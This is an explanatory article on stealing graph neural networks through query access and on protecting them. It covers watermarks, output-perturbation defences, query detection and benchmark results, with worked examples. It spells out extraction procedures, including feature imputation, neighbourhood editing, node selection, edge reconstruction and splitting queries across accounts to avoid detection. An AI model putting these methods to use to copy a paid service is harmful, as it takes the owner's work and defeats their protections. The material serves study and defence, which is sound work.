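# Watermarking and stealing graph neural networks trained for node classification

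## Graph neural networks, node classification and model theft

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. For example, scientific papers form a graph whose edges are citations, and an online shop's products form one whose edges connect products that customers often buy together. Node classification is the task of predicting a label for each node, such as a paper's topic or a product's category, from the node's own features and those of the nodes around it.

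Training such a model costs money, which an owner can earn back by selling predictions while keeping the model on a private server. But a customer who collects enough predictions can train a working copy on them. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. One response is a watermark, a secret behaviour that the owner trains into the model in the hope of recognising it later. Because the thief trains on the model's predictions rather than copying its parameters, a watermark helps against this kind of theft only if the copy learns it from those predictions.

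### How the network labels a node

Each node has a list of numbers called its features. In a citation graph, these usually record which words occur in the paper. Cora, a small citation graph that most studies in this field use, has 1,433 features per paper. The matrix X contains the features, with one row per node. The adjacency matrix A contains the edges; its entry for nodes i and j is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not. An ordinary classifier would process each row of X separately, whereas each layer of a graph neural network replaces a node's features with a combination of its own and its neighbours', a process called message passing.

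The standard example is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. With two layers it computes

Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W₀ ) W₁ )

Here W₀ and W₁ are the weights that training adjusts. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Softmax turns each row of the result into probabilities over the labels, and the label with the largest probability is the prediction.

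The matrix Â is the adjacency matrix A after two changes. The first adds a self-loop, an edge from a node to itself, to every node so that its own features are combined with those of its neighbors. This gives Ã = A + I, where I is the identity matrix. The second rescales the entries to give Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2), where D̃ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of Ã. The entry of Â for two joined nodes i and j is therefore 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of edges at node i, including its self-loop. Kipf and Welling chose this scaling to keep the numbers from exploding or vanishing over several layers.

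A graph of three papers is small enough to work by hand. Paper 1 has a citation link to paper 2, and paper 2 has one to paper 3. Each paper has two features, one for biology words and one for physics words, and the two labels are biology and physics. Let both weight matrices be the identity, so that they change nothing and the label is simply the larger of the two mixed features. With self-loops the three papers have 2, 3 and 2 edges, which gives

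```
      0.500  0.408  0
Â  =  0.408  0.333  0.408
      0      0.408  0.500
```

Suppose papers 1 and 2 are about biology, with features (1, 0), and paper 3 is about physics, with features (0, 1). If we round only at the end, the first layer gives paper 1 the values 0.500·(1, 0) + 0.408·(1, 0) = (0.908, 0). Paper 2 gets (0.742, 0.408), because its sum also includes paper 3's features. The second layer mixes these values again and gives paper 1 0.500·(0.908, 0) + 0.408·(0.742, 0.408) = (0.757, 0.167). Softmax turns this into a 64% probability of biology. The 0.167 for physics comes entirely from paper 3, even though paper 1 has no link to it, because two layers carry information two steps.

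If only paper 2's features change, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the first layer gives (0.500, 0.408) for paper 1 and (0.408, 0.742) for paper 2. The second layer gives (0.417, 0.507) for paper 1, a 52% probability of physics. Paper 1's label has flipped even though its own words are unchanged. An attacker who records a node's features and label, but not its surroundings, therefore has only part of the input that produced the label.

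Two other designs, GAT and GraphSAGE, recur in the research on theft. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced GAT, which replaces the fixed entries of Â with weights that the network computes from the features of the two connected nodes, so that some neighbours count for more than others. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, which takes a random sample of a node's neighbours, combines their features with a trained function and attaches the result to the node's own features.

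### What a customer can send

Kipf and Welling trained their network on only 20 labelled papers per class, but training also used the features and citations of every paper in the graph, including the test papers. This is the transductive setting, in which the graph is fixed and some labels are missing. In the inductive setting, the model must also label nodes, or entire graphs, that were absent during training. Hamilton and colleagues were motivated by services whose graphs keep growing, such as a discussion site with new posts every minute. A common inductive test uses protein graphs from different human tissues. Veličković and colleagues trained on 20 of these graphs, tuned on two and tested on two that the model had never processed.

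The queries a customer can send depend on the setting. If a service covers one fixed graph, the customer normally names a node already in it and cannot choose that node's features or neighbours. An attacker can partly get round this limit. *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a financial credit network in which an attacker opens several accounts, and so knows their profiles and their transactions with others. An inductive service restricts queries far less. The customer sends features and edges for one new node or for a complete graph, and the graph need not be real.

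This matters as much to the owner as to the thief. If the secret test for a watermark is an invented graph, the owner can run the test only on a service that accepts outside graphs.

The distinction is more about how a model is trained and served than about its formula. W₀ has one row per feature and W₁ has one column per label, and neither matrix's size depends on the number of nodes. Anyone who has a GCN's weights can therefore use them on another graph with the same kind of features, though the predicted labels may be inaccurate if the new graph differs much from the original.

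### Owner, attacker and verifier

The owner trains the target model and offers it as a paid service. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the usual form of this service in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. A cloud platform charges per query and returns an output for each input, without revealing the model's design or weights. Some services return only the predicted label, while others return a probability for every label, which gives the customer more information.

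The attacker is a customer with black-box access, who can only send queries to the model and receive its answers. Attackers differ in what else they know. Wu and colleagues sort this knowledge into the features of the nodes the attacker controls, the edges around those nodes, and a shadow graph, which is a separate graph from the same domain, such as another community in the same social network. An attacker may have or lack each of these, which makes eight cases. Wu and colleagues built attacks for the seven cases in which the attacker has at least one. Later attacks use synthetic inputs to cover the case in which the attacker has none.

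Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the stolen model performs about as well as the target or gives about the same predictions. Its weights and architecture may be completely different from the target's. Comparing the two models' weights would therefore not establish whether one was stolen, even if a court ordered the suspect to hand over the suspected copy.

The third party is the verifier, either the owner or someone acting for the owner, who suspects that a rival's service runs on a stolen model. The verifier has to judge the model by its behaviour because, like the attacker who stole the original, they can only send queries and record the answers. Their only advantage is a secret set of checks that the owner fixed in advance.

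### What researchers measure

In model extraction, an attacker builds a model using only query access to a target model, without its weights. The attacker's model is called the surrogate (sometimes "substitute"). The query budget is the number of queries the attacker may send.

Two measures describe the surrogate: accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test nodes that a model labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate and target give the same label, whether or not it is correct. If, out of 100 test nodes, the target mislabels nodes 1 to 10 and the surrogate mislabels nodes 11 to 20, each has an accuracy of 90%. They agree only on the other 80 nodes, so fidelity is 80%. A surrogate that repeated all of the target's mistakes and made no others would also have an accuracy of 90%, but its fidelity would be 100%. Accuracy alone would not show that this second surrogate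 imitates the target much more closely.

Many studies also report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all labels with equal weight, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of nodes given that label that truly have it) and recall (the share of nodes with that label that the model labels correctly). The utility drop of a defended model, meaning one with some protection built in, is how much less accurate it is than the same model without protection, in percentage points.

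A watermark is a secret behaviour that the owner puts into a model during training to establish ownership. It often relies on triggers, which are secret inputs such as a random graph or an unusual pattern of feature values. The watermarked model gives these inputs labels chosen by the owner. A fingerprint serves the same purpose but relies on behaviour the model already has, usually with nothing embedded. The verification rate is the share of the owner's secret checks that a model passes. For triggers, many papers call it watermark accuracy. Watermark survival is the verification rate on the surrogate.

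Suppose the owner holds 20 triggers. The defended model gives the chosen label on all 20, a verification rate of 100%, and the surrogate gives it on 6, so survival is 30%. How strongly that 30% suggests theft depends on how often a model that was not stolen would pass the same checks. With seven labels, a model that picked labels uniformly at random would pass about one check in seven. Fidelity does not measure survival, because it is computed on ordinary test nodes, and a surrogate can match the target on nearly all of those while failing on every trigger.

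### The graphs and the benchmark

For some years each study of theft or watermarking used its own graphs, budgets and measures, so the results were hard to compare. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran many published methods on the same ten graphs. Average degree is the mean number of neighbours per node, and edge homophily is the fraction of edges that join two nodes with the same label. The values below exclude self-loops and come from *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) for eight graphs, *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) for RomanEmpire, and *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) for OGBN-Arxiv.

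| Graph | Nodes | Average degree | Classes | Edge homophily | What a node is | What an edge means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 3.9 | 7 (topics) | 0.81 | Paper | One paper cites the other |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 2.7 | 6 (topics) | 0.74 | Paper | One paper cites the other |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 4.5 | 3 (types of diabetes) | 0.80 | Medical paper | One paper cites the other |
| CoauthorCS | 18,333 | 8.9 | 15 (fields of study) | 0.81 | Author in computer science | The two wrote a paper together |
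| CoauthorPhysics | 34,493 | 14.4 | 5 (fields of study) | 0.93 | Author in physics | The two wrote a paper together |
| Computers | 13,752 | 35.8 | 10 (product categories) | 0.78 | Amazon product | Customers often buy both |
| Photo | 7,650 | 31.1 | 8 (product categories) | 0.83 | Amazon product | Customers often buy both |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 169,343 | 13.7 | 40 (subject areas) | 0.65 | Paper | One paper cites the other |
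| RomanEmpire | 22,662 | 2.9 | 18 (grammatical roles) | 0.05 | Word in Wikipedia's article on the Roman Empire | The words are adjacent or depend on each other in the sentence |
| AmazonRatings | 24,492 | 7.6 | 5 (bands of average rating) | 0.38 | Amazon book, CD, DVD or video | Customers often buy both |

Some of these entries differ from the benchmark's own table. Computers and Photo are co-purchase graphs, but Zhao and colleagues list them under "Web link". *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) introduced them together with the two coauthor graphs, which the benchmark lists under "Citation".

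The edge homophily values differ because the benchmark evidently counts the self-loops that a GCN adds. It reports 0.291 for RomanEmpire, while Platonov and colleagues report 0.05 for the same graph. The benchmark's edge count of 44,258 equals the 32,927 real edges plus half an edge for each of the 22,662 nodes. A self-loop joins a node to its own label, so adding self-loops raises homophily. In the three-paper example, with the labels biology, biology and physics, one of the two edges joins equal labels, so homophily is 0.5. Adding three self-loops at half an edge each raises it to 2.5 out of 3.5, or 0.71. AmazonRatings rises in the same way from 0.38 to 0.452.

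The benchmark also seems to have counted each one-way citation in OGBN-Arxiv as half an edge. Its edge count of 667,793 is half the sum of the 1,166,243 edges listed in *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021) and the 169,343 self-loops. The benchmark reports an average degree of 7.9 and a homophily of 0.699. With citations as ordinary two-way links, the average degree is 13.7, and *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) puts the homophily at 0.654. The self-loops change little for Computers and Photo because these graphs have so many real edges.

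Graphs with low homophily are called heterophilic. In this set, they are RomanEmpire and AmazonRatings. Edge homophily is a rough measure because it ignores how many labels there are and how common each one is. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* gives the example of a random graph in which 90% of the nodes have one label and 10% the other. Its edges are unrelated to the labels, but its homophily is still 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. PubMed and CoauthorCS have similar edge homophily, at 0.80 and 0.81, but a measure that corrects for the labels gives 0.77 for PubMed, which has three classes, and 0.96 for CoauthorCS, which has fifteen. Neighbours can also be informative when homophily is low. Words in RomanEmpire rarely share a grammatical role with their neighbours, but roles follow one another in regular ways. Platonov and colleagues found that a neighbour's label carries more information in this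 graph than in the other heterophilic graphs they compared.

GraphIP-Bench tests every method under the same protocol. Zhao and colleagues divide the nodes of each graph into four non-overlapping sets for training, validation, testing and queries. Attackers get query budgets of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 times the size of the test set; for Cora, which has 1,000 test nodes in its standard split, the middle budget is 250 queries. Nine of the twelve attacks start from real graph data and three generate their own inputs. Each attack runs with features and edges, with features only, with edges only and with neither. The twelve defences comprise four watermarks, one fingerprint and seven methods that alter the model's answers or look for suspicious queries. The usual target is a GCN with 16 hidden units, but two of the watermarks use networks with 128, which makes comparisons with them less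 exact. Results are averages over three random seeds, or ten for the fingerprint on Computers and Photo. One track runs the attacks on undefended models, and another examines each defence on the protected model alone, where "fidelity" means agreement between the defended model and the original. In the joint track, Zhao and colleagues run every attack against every defended model at a budget of 0.25.

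## Stealing a graph model compared with stealing an image model

Researchers learned to steal ordinary classifiers, including image classifiers, before they turned to graphs. An image service computes each label from the pixels of one picture, so every picture and its label form a complete training example for the surrogate. An attacker can easily get more pictures by downloading them or by cropping and recolouring the ones already collected, so query budgets are large. One 2025 attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs, used 25,000 queries.

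Cora has 2,708 nodes, so 25,000 queries would cover the whole graph nine times. On a service with one fixed graph, repeat queries would be useless because they return the same label for the same node, so an attacker could collect at most 2,708 labels. Each label is also harder to learn from than an image label, because it depends on nodes that the attacker did not query.

An attacker who can add nodes could avoid this dependence by adding nodes with no edges. The only nonzero entry in such a node's row of Â is the 1 from its self-loop, so the GCN formula reduces to softmax(ReLU(xW₀)W₁), where x is the node's own row of features. This is an ordinary classifier with the same weights as the full model, and the attacker could query it like an image model. DeFazio and Ramesh (2020), in *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks*, considered this shortcut but rejected it because a long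 series of unconnected nodes would look highly suspicious to the owner.

### How many nodes influence one answer

Since two layers carry information two steps, the number of nodes behind one answer depends on how many edges each node has. If every node has d neighbours and no short loops bring the same node in twice, it is 1 + d + d(d − 1) = 1 + d². At Cora's average degree of 3.9 the estimate is about 16. For Computers, where the average degree is 35.8, it is about 1,280, or 9% of the graph. (With the benchmark's figure of 36.8 it would be about 1,360.)

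Hubs, which are nodes with very many edges, raise these numbers because a hub is a neighbour of many nodes and adds all its own neighbours to each one's two-step neighbourhood. When degrees vary, the average of 1 + d² is larger than the average degree alone would suggest, because the average of the squared degrees exceeds the square of the average. Suppose half the nodes have one neighbour and half have seven. The average degree is 4, which would give 17 nodes if all degrees were equal, but the average of the squares is (1 + 49)/2 = 25, so the estimate becomes 26. Shared neighbours make the true number lower than the estimate, since the formula counts some nodes twice. DeFazio and Ramesh picked ten Cora papers at random from those with between 10 and 150 nodes in their two-step neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods ranged from 11 to 141 nodes and averaged 46. Their selection left out the smallest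 neighbourhoods, so 46 is too high for a typical paper, but the range shows that the average degree is a poor guide to any single answer.

As Zhao and colleagues point out, the query budget alone therefore does not determine what an attacker learns. Two attackers could each make 250 queries on Cora, the benchmark's middle budget. One might know only the features and labels of 250 papers, while the other also knows every citation within two steps of them. At 16 nodes per neighbourhood, the 250 neighbourhoods would contain 4,000 nodes if none overlapped, which is more than Cora has. Overlaps reduce that number, but the second attacker may still know much of the graph's structure.

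### The basic attack when the edges are known

Attack-0, as Wu and colleagues call it, is the simplest attack that uses such a map. The attacker controls or can observe a random set of nodes, called the attack nodes, and knows their features and the edges within two steps of them, but doesn't know the features of any other nodes.

The attacker first queries the target model on the attack nodes and records the label it returns for each. The surrogate trains on these labels instead of the true ones, so it learns the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Next, the attacker gathers the surrounding nodes and edges into one training graph. The attacker doesn't know the features of most of these surrounding nodes, and a GCN cannot run with blank rows in the feature matrix X.

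The third step fills in the blanks. Linked nodes tend to have similar features, so the attacker estimates an unknown node's features from the attack nodes near it:

x′ = α · (1/n) Σⱼ xⱼ/Dⱼ + (1 − α) · (1/m) Σₖ xₖ/Dₖ

The first sum runs over the n attack nodes one step away and the second over the m attack nodes two steps away. Dⱼ is the degree of node j, so a neighbour with few edges counts for more than one with many. The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the closer nodes.

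Suppose an unlabelled paper has two attack nodes as neighbours, one with features (1, 0) and degree 2, the other with features (0, 1) and degree 4. Dividing each node's features by its degree gives (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.25), which average to (0.25, 0.125). Another attack node, two steps away, has features (1, 0) and degree 5, which gives (0.2, 0). With α = 0.8, the estimate is 0.8·(0.25, 0.125) + 0.2·(0.2, 0) = (0.24, 0.10). The attacker therefore treats the paper as somewhat more about the first subject than the second.

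Finally, the attacker trains a two-layer GCN on this graph. Only the attack nodes have labels. The filled-in nodes only supply the messages that the attack nodes would have received in the real graph.

Wu and colleagues queried about a quarter of the nodes in each of three citation graphs and reached a fidelity of 0.896 on Cora, 0.848 on CiteSeer and 0.890 on PubMed. They also tried versions with less and with more filling in:

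| What the surrogate trains on | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only, in an ordinary neural network | 59.0% | 63.2% | 76.1% |
| Graph without filled-in nodes | 86.9% | 81.6% | 87.9% |
| Filled-in nodes one step away | 89.6% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Filled-in nodes up to two steps away | 88.9% | 83.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the gain came from using a graph. On Cora, using the graph instead of the ordinary network added 28 points, while filling in invented features added fewer than three. On CiteSeer and PubMed, the gain from filling in was no larger than about one standard deviation of the results without it, so only the Cora results clearly supported this step. Filling in nodes two steps away made the results slightly worse on all three graphs. Changing α mostly moved the results by less than five points. Higher values helped on Cora and CiteSeer, but there was no steady trend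 on PubMed.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, partly because the attack used so many queries. A quarter of Cora is about 680 queries, and a quarter of PubMed is about 4,900. The owner had trained the Cora model on 140 labelled papers and the PubMed model on 60, so the attacker obtained far more labels than the owner had used. Even so, the copy's accuracy on PubMed was 73.6%, compared with the target's 80.0%. The experiment showed that a graph model can be stolen, but not whether an attacker could do it with far fewer queries.

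### Changing the graph to get new answers

If a fixed graph yields too few answers, an attacker can change the graph. DeFazio and Ramesh assumed an attacker who controls one node's entire two-step neighbourhood and can edit the features and edges in it. The attacker also knows, for each label, which words are typical of papers with that label and how many words such papers have.

The attacker chooses a label, such as one of Cora's seven topics, and gives every node in the neighbourhood new features drawn at random from that topic's typical words. The attacker also adds an edge between every pair of nodes in the neighbourhood. Without these edges, hidden nodes three and four steps from the centre would still strongly influence the target's predictions and could outweigh the new features. The attacker then records the predictions and repeats the process several times for every topic. Each edited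 neighbourhood becomes a separate piece of the surrogate's training graph.

The hidden nodes remain a problem, since the target uses them and the surrogate cannot. The attacker therefore adds invented nodes to the training graph in their place. If the target gives an outer node a higher probability for some topic than it gives the centre, a hidden neighbour has probably raised that probability. The attacker gives the outer node new neighbours of that topic, in proportion to the difference in probability and to the node's degree. For a difference of 0.3, a degree of 5 and the factor of 2 set in the experiments, this adds 0.3 · 2 · 5 = 3 nodes. These exist only in the attacker's own copy of the graph, so adding them requires no queries and the owner cannot detect them.

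With ten edited versions per topic, the surrogates for the ten Cora neighbourhoods reached an average fidelity of 77%, ranging from 64% to 80%. Adding versions raised fidelity at first, then made little difference. In one neighbourhood of 48 nodes, fidelity was 67% with one version per topic, 82% with five and 83% with a hundred. In another of 13 nodes, it started at 36% and rose to 82%. Results on PubMed followed the same pattern and also levelled off at about 83%.

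This attack also shows how hard it is to count queries on a graph. A hundred versions for each of seven topics makes 700 edits, but the model returns labels for all 48 nodes after each edit, or 33,600 labels. That is more than twelve times the number of papers in Cora, though the labels all come from a neighbourhood that makes up less than 2% of the graph.

The attack is much less practical than its fidelity suggests. Connecting every pair among 48 nodes takes 1,128 edges, about a fifth as many as Cora contains, and any owner who watches the graph would notice. DeFazio and Ramesh estimated that on a social network, where people often have hundreds of friends, controlling a two-step neighbourhood would take around 10,000 cooperating users. They also took the typical words for each topic from the dataset, which a real attacker might not have. When Zhao and colleagues compared attacks in a common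 test, their version of this one had between 67% and 69% fidelity on Cora at every budget, well below attacks that query existing nodes.

### Choosing which nodes to query

An attacker with a small query budget can also choose nodes more carefully. Attack-0 picks them at random, so it may use many queries on near-identical papers in the same part of the graph. CEGA, an attack that Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025, picks nodes by centrality and entropy. Centrality measures how well connected a node is, and a central node's features affect the labels of many others. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0.69 when a model gives two labels probabilities of 0.5 each, but only 0.06 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Querying a node with such low entropy would probably confirm what the attacker already expects.

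CEGA's budget was 20 queries per class. On CoauthorCS, which has 15 classes, that is 300 queries, or 1.6% of the nodes. Attack-0 used a quarter of the graph. Wang, Lin and colleagues reported 93.4% fidelity on CoauthorCS, and Zhao and colleagues got about 90% with a similar budget.

The benchmark results for CiteSeer show when careful selection pays off. The attacker here has both features and edges, and all numbers are fidelity in percent:

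| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0 | 62.9 | 69.9 | 82.8 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| CEGA | 68.6 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 86.3 | 87.2 |
| DeFazio and Ramesh | 55.9 | 50.0 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 52.7 |

At 100 queries, CEGA is ten points ahead of random selection. At 250 the two are level, and at 1,000 random selection is slightly better. Choosing nodes well matters most when the owner limits the attacker to very few queries.

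The table also shows fidelity levelling off as the query budget grows. On CiteSeer, Attack-0 gains 20 points between 50 and 250 queries but only seven more by 1,000. On Cora, CEGA reaches 91.5% at 250 queries and gains two more points by 1,000. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most attacks on the small graphs with high homophily are close to their limit by the middle budget, and that the strongest attacks then exceed 90% fidelity on most of the ten graphs. For CiteSeer it would be more accurate to say that the gains slow down, since seven points is still a useful improvement. The budgets are multiples of the test set size, so the same budget allows more queries on some graphs than on others. Attack-0 stays at about 77% on OGBN-Arxiv from the smallest budget to the largest, but that graph's official test set has 48,603 papers, so even the smallest budget allows about 2,400 queries.

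Because fidelity levels off as queries increase, an owner has to set a very tight query limit to hinder a thief much. Cutting the limit from 1,000 queries to 250 lowers a thief's fidelity on CiteSeer by a few points, but it may take away most of the service from an honest customer.

CEGA did poorly on Computers, with a fidelity of 36% at the smallest budget and 54% at the largest, where Attack-0 reached 80%. Its three runs at the largest budget also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points. Zhao and colleagues blame the graph's high average degree, which they think makes selection by centrality unstable when a few hubs dominate. That is plausible, but the target model was also unstable. The undefended GCN averaged only 44.6% accuracy on Computers, with a standard deviation of 22 points, so CEGA was sometimes copying a model that had barely learned the task.

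At AAAI 2026, Podhajski and colleagues presented another way to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Their attack first obtains the model's backbone, the part that turns features and edges into an internal description of each node, without querying the target. The sizes of the weight matrices suggest why this could save so many queries. In a GCN for Cora with 16 hidden units, the first layer's matrix W₀ has 1,433 × 16 = 22,928 weights, and the second layer's matrix W₁ has 16 × 7 = 112. An attacker who already had a good substitute for the first layer would need the target's answers only to determine the 112 weights that turn the internal description into labels. A query limit would then offer even less protection, because most of the surrogate would exist before the first query.

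### Limiting what the answers reveal

An owner can also make each answer less useful. Zhao and colleagues tested seven such defences. Two add random noise to the returned scores, with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.20. Another rounds each score to two bits, which leaves four possible values, and another returns only the label.

The other three adapt methods designed for image models. PRADA checks the distances between a customer's queries for unusual patterns, which it treats as a sign of theft. Adaptive misinformation gives wrong answers to suspicious queries. Gradient redirection alters the answers so that training a surrogate on them moves its weights in the wrong direction.

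The table below shows how much accuracy honest users lose and the fidelity Attack-0 still reaches at the middle budget. Accuracy lost is in percentage points, and a negative number means the defended model happened to score higher than the undefended one.

| Defence | Cora: accuracy lost | Cora: fidelity | CiteSeer: accuracy lost | CiteSeer: fidelity | PubMed: accuracy lost | PubMed: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
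| Weak noise | 0.0 | 92.3% | 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.1 | 94.9% |
| Strong noise | 0.2 | 89.7% | 1.5 | 86.2% | 2.1 | 92.9% |
| Two-bit rounding | 6.1 | 86.8% | 13.9 | 83.2% | 0.4 | 94.3% |
| Label only | −0.2 | 92.9% | −1.0 | 91.6% | −0.2 | 94.9% |
| PRADA | 39.2 | 42.4% | −1.5 | 33.5% | 0.0 | 59.9% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 38.4 | 59.2% | 28.0 | 60.3% | 33.9 | 62.1% |
| Gradient redirection | −0.4 | 92.9% | −0.6 | 91.6% | −0.3 | 94.9% |

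These fidelities are best compared with one another, not with the earlier results for undefended models. On CiteSeer, Attack-0 reached 82.8% fidelity against an undefended model in one set of runs and 91.6% against a label-only service in another. Hiding the scores is very unlikely to have improved the attack by nine points, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some other way.

Returning only the label does not reduce accuracy for honest users, though they lose the scores that show how sure the model is. It also does not hinder the thief. Attack-0 used only labels, and DeFazio and Ramesh found in preliminary tests that their surrogate matched the target better when they trained it on the top label alone than on all the probabilities. This surprised them because the other probabilities should show which label came second and by how much. If the result holds more widely, attackers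 do not need the scores that the owner hides.

Adding noise to the scores fails for a related reason. If the scores for two labels are 0.9 and 0.1, noise of 0.05 almost never changes which is larger, so the thief still gets the right label. Noise strong enough to change many labels would also give honest users wrong answers.

Rounding causes this problem even without randomness. Suppose the four allowed values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the model gives its two leading labels 0.40 and 0.30. Both round to 1/3, so the customer can no longer tell which label scored higher. On CiteSeer, rounding lowered accuracy for honest users by 14 points, and the thief's model still reached 83% fidelity.

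Attack-0 reached exactly the same fidelity against gradient redirection as against label-only output on all three graphs. This suggests that the defence rarely changed the top label, which is all the attack uses. On Photo, gradient redirection was worse than no defence, because average accuracy fell by 23 points and the thief still reached 95% fidelity, although accuracy varied widely between runs.

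Adaptive misinformation reduces fidelity, but it makes the service nearly unusable. Honest users of the Cora model would get the right label 41% of the time instead of 79%.

PRADA, which relies on query detection, was by far the best of the seven defences on CiteSeer, PubMed, OGBN-Arxiv and AmazonRatings. Honest users lost less than one point of accuracy or none on these four graphs, while Attack-0's fidelity fell to 34%, 60%, 16% and 34% respectively. Zhao and colleagues describe query detection as trading usefulness for protection, which is true on Cora. PRADA also reduced accuracy by 23 points on RomanEmpire and 12 points on CoauthorCS.

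An owner should still be careful with these results, partly because the accuracy and fidelity figures come from separate runs. Where accuracy did not fall, the detector apparently did not react to the test queries, but it might still react to some honest customers. Attack-0 queries ordinary nodes of the graph, as an honest customer does, so a detector can tell the two apart by little except the overall pattern of a customer's requests. A large customer with a legitimate reason to query thousands of nodes could produce a similar pattern.

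A thief can also spread the queries over several accounts, as the attacker does in the credit network that Wu and colleagues describe, so that no single account shows the full pattern. The owner would then have to link queries across customers to catch the thief, and Zhao and colleagues did not test that setting.

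## Stealing a model when the edges are missing

Attack-0 needs every edge within two steps of the nodes it queries, but many attackers do not know these edges. Wu and colleagues describe an attacker who exploits a flaw in a financial credit system and obtains customers' profiles but not their transactions. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of private accounts on a social network, where an attacker can collect profiles without learning who knows whom. It also mentions companies that keep customer data and the relationship graph in separate departments, so an insider in one department has only one of the two.

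An attacker in this setting has features and can get labels, but has no adjacency matrix A. The attacker can train a surrogate without edges, as an ordinary classifier, but it then copies the target poorly. Alternatively, the attacker can infer the edges, which is called graph reconstruction, and train the surrogate on a connected graph.

Link stealing is a different attack, in which the attacker tries to find out whether an edge joins two particular nodes in the owner's private training graph. In *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024), the attacker sends each node to the service on its own, and a classifier then predicts from the two answers whether the nodes are linked. Link stealing fails if the prediction is wrong, whereas an attacker who only wants a surrogate can use wrong edges as long as the surrogate labels nodes as the target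 does.

### Joining nodes with similar features

The simplest reconstruction joins nodes with similar features. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two feature vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For papers represented by word counts, it is 1 if two papers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words.

Take four papers with counts of biology words and physics words: A = (3, 0), B = (2, 1), C = (1, 2) and D = (0, 3). The similarity of A and B is (3·2 + 0·1)/(3·√5) = 0.89. The full set is:

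| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| B | 0.89 | – | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.80 | – | 0.89 |
| D | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | – |

A nearest-neighbour graph joins each node to the k nodes most similar to it. With k = 1, A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are C and D, which gives two separate pairs. With k = 2, A's nearest neighbours are B and C, B's are A and C, C's are D and B, and D's are C and B. This gives five of the six possible edges, all except A–D. A third option is to join every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 gives the chain A–B–C–D.

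The same features have produced three different graphs, and nothing in the features shows which is closest to the real one. If A cites D, all three graphs miss that citation. Nearest-neighbour graphs also often contain nodes with extremely many edges, as Shen and colleagues point out. A survey paper that uses some of every topic's vocabulary could become a neighbour of hundreds of others. Attackers therefore usually treat such a graph as a starting point.

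### Learning the edges from the target's labels

Attack-1, by Wu and colleagues, covers an attacker who has the features of the attack nodes and no edges. It uses Learning Discrete Structures (LDS), a method that Franceschi and colleagues published in 2019 for ordinary training on data without a graph. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker queries the attack nodes and records the target's labels.
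2. Each pair of attack nodes gets a probability of being linked.
3. The attacker draws a random graph from these probabilities, trains a GCN on some of the labelled nodes and counts its errors on the others.
4. The attacker raises the probability of edges that reduce the errors and lowers the probability of edges that increase them, then returns to step 3.
5. When the probabilities settle, the attacker trains the surrogate on the resulting graph.

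Suppose the target labels papers A, B and C biology and D physics. The edge C–D mixes D's physics words into C, which makes C harder to classify as biology, so the edge's probability falls even though C and D are as similar as any pair in the table. The target's labels therefore correct a mistake that a graph built from the features alone would contain.

The number of node pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, so the roughly 680 attack nodes on Cora form about 230,000 pairs, and the 4,900 on PubMed form about 12 million. Wu and colleagues set the density of the learned graph close to that of the real graph, which leaves few nodes isolated. Attack-1 therefore skips the step in which Attack-0 generates features for unknown neighbours.

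The table compares the two attacks with an ordinary neural network that ignores edges. All numbers are percentages. The target models' accuracy was 81.6% on Cora, 71.3% on CiteSeer and 80.0% on PubMed.

| Surrogate | Cora: accuracy | Cora: fidelity | CiteSeer: accuracy | CiteSeer: fidelity | PubMed: accuracy | PubMed: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0, real edges | 79.9 | 89.6 | 68.4 | 84.8 | 73.6 | 89.0 |
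| Attack-1, invented edges | 79.8 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Ordinary network, no edges | 57.7 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 63.2 | 72.7 | 76.1 |

Attack-1's surrogate, trained without the real edges, had fidelity three to nine points lower than one trained with them. Its accuracy was almost the same, and slightly higher on CiteSeer and PubMed. Fidelity was lower because the surrogate's mistakes matched the target's less often. It disagreed with the target on 246 of CiteSeer's 1,000 test papers, compared with 152 for Attack-0.

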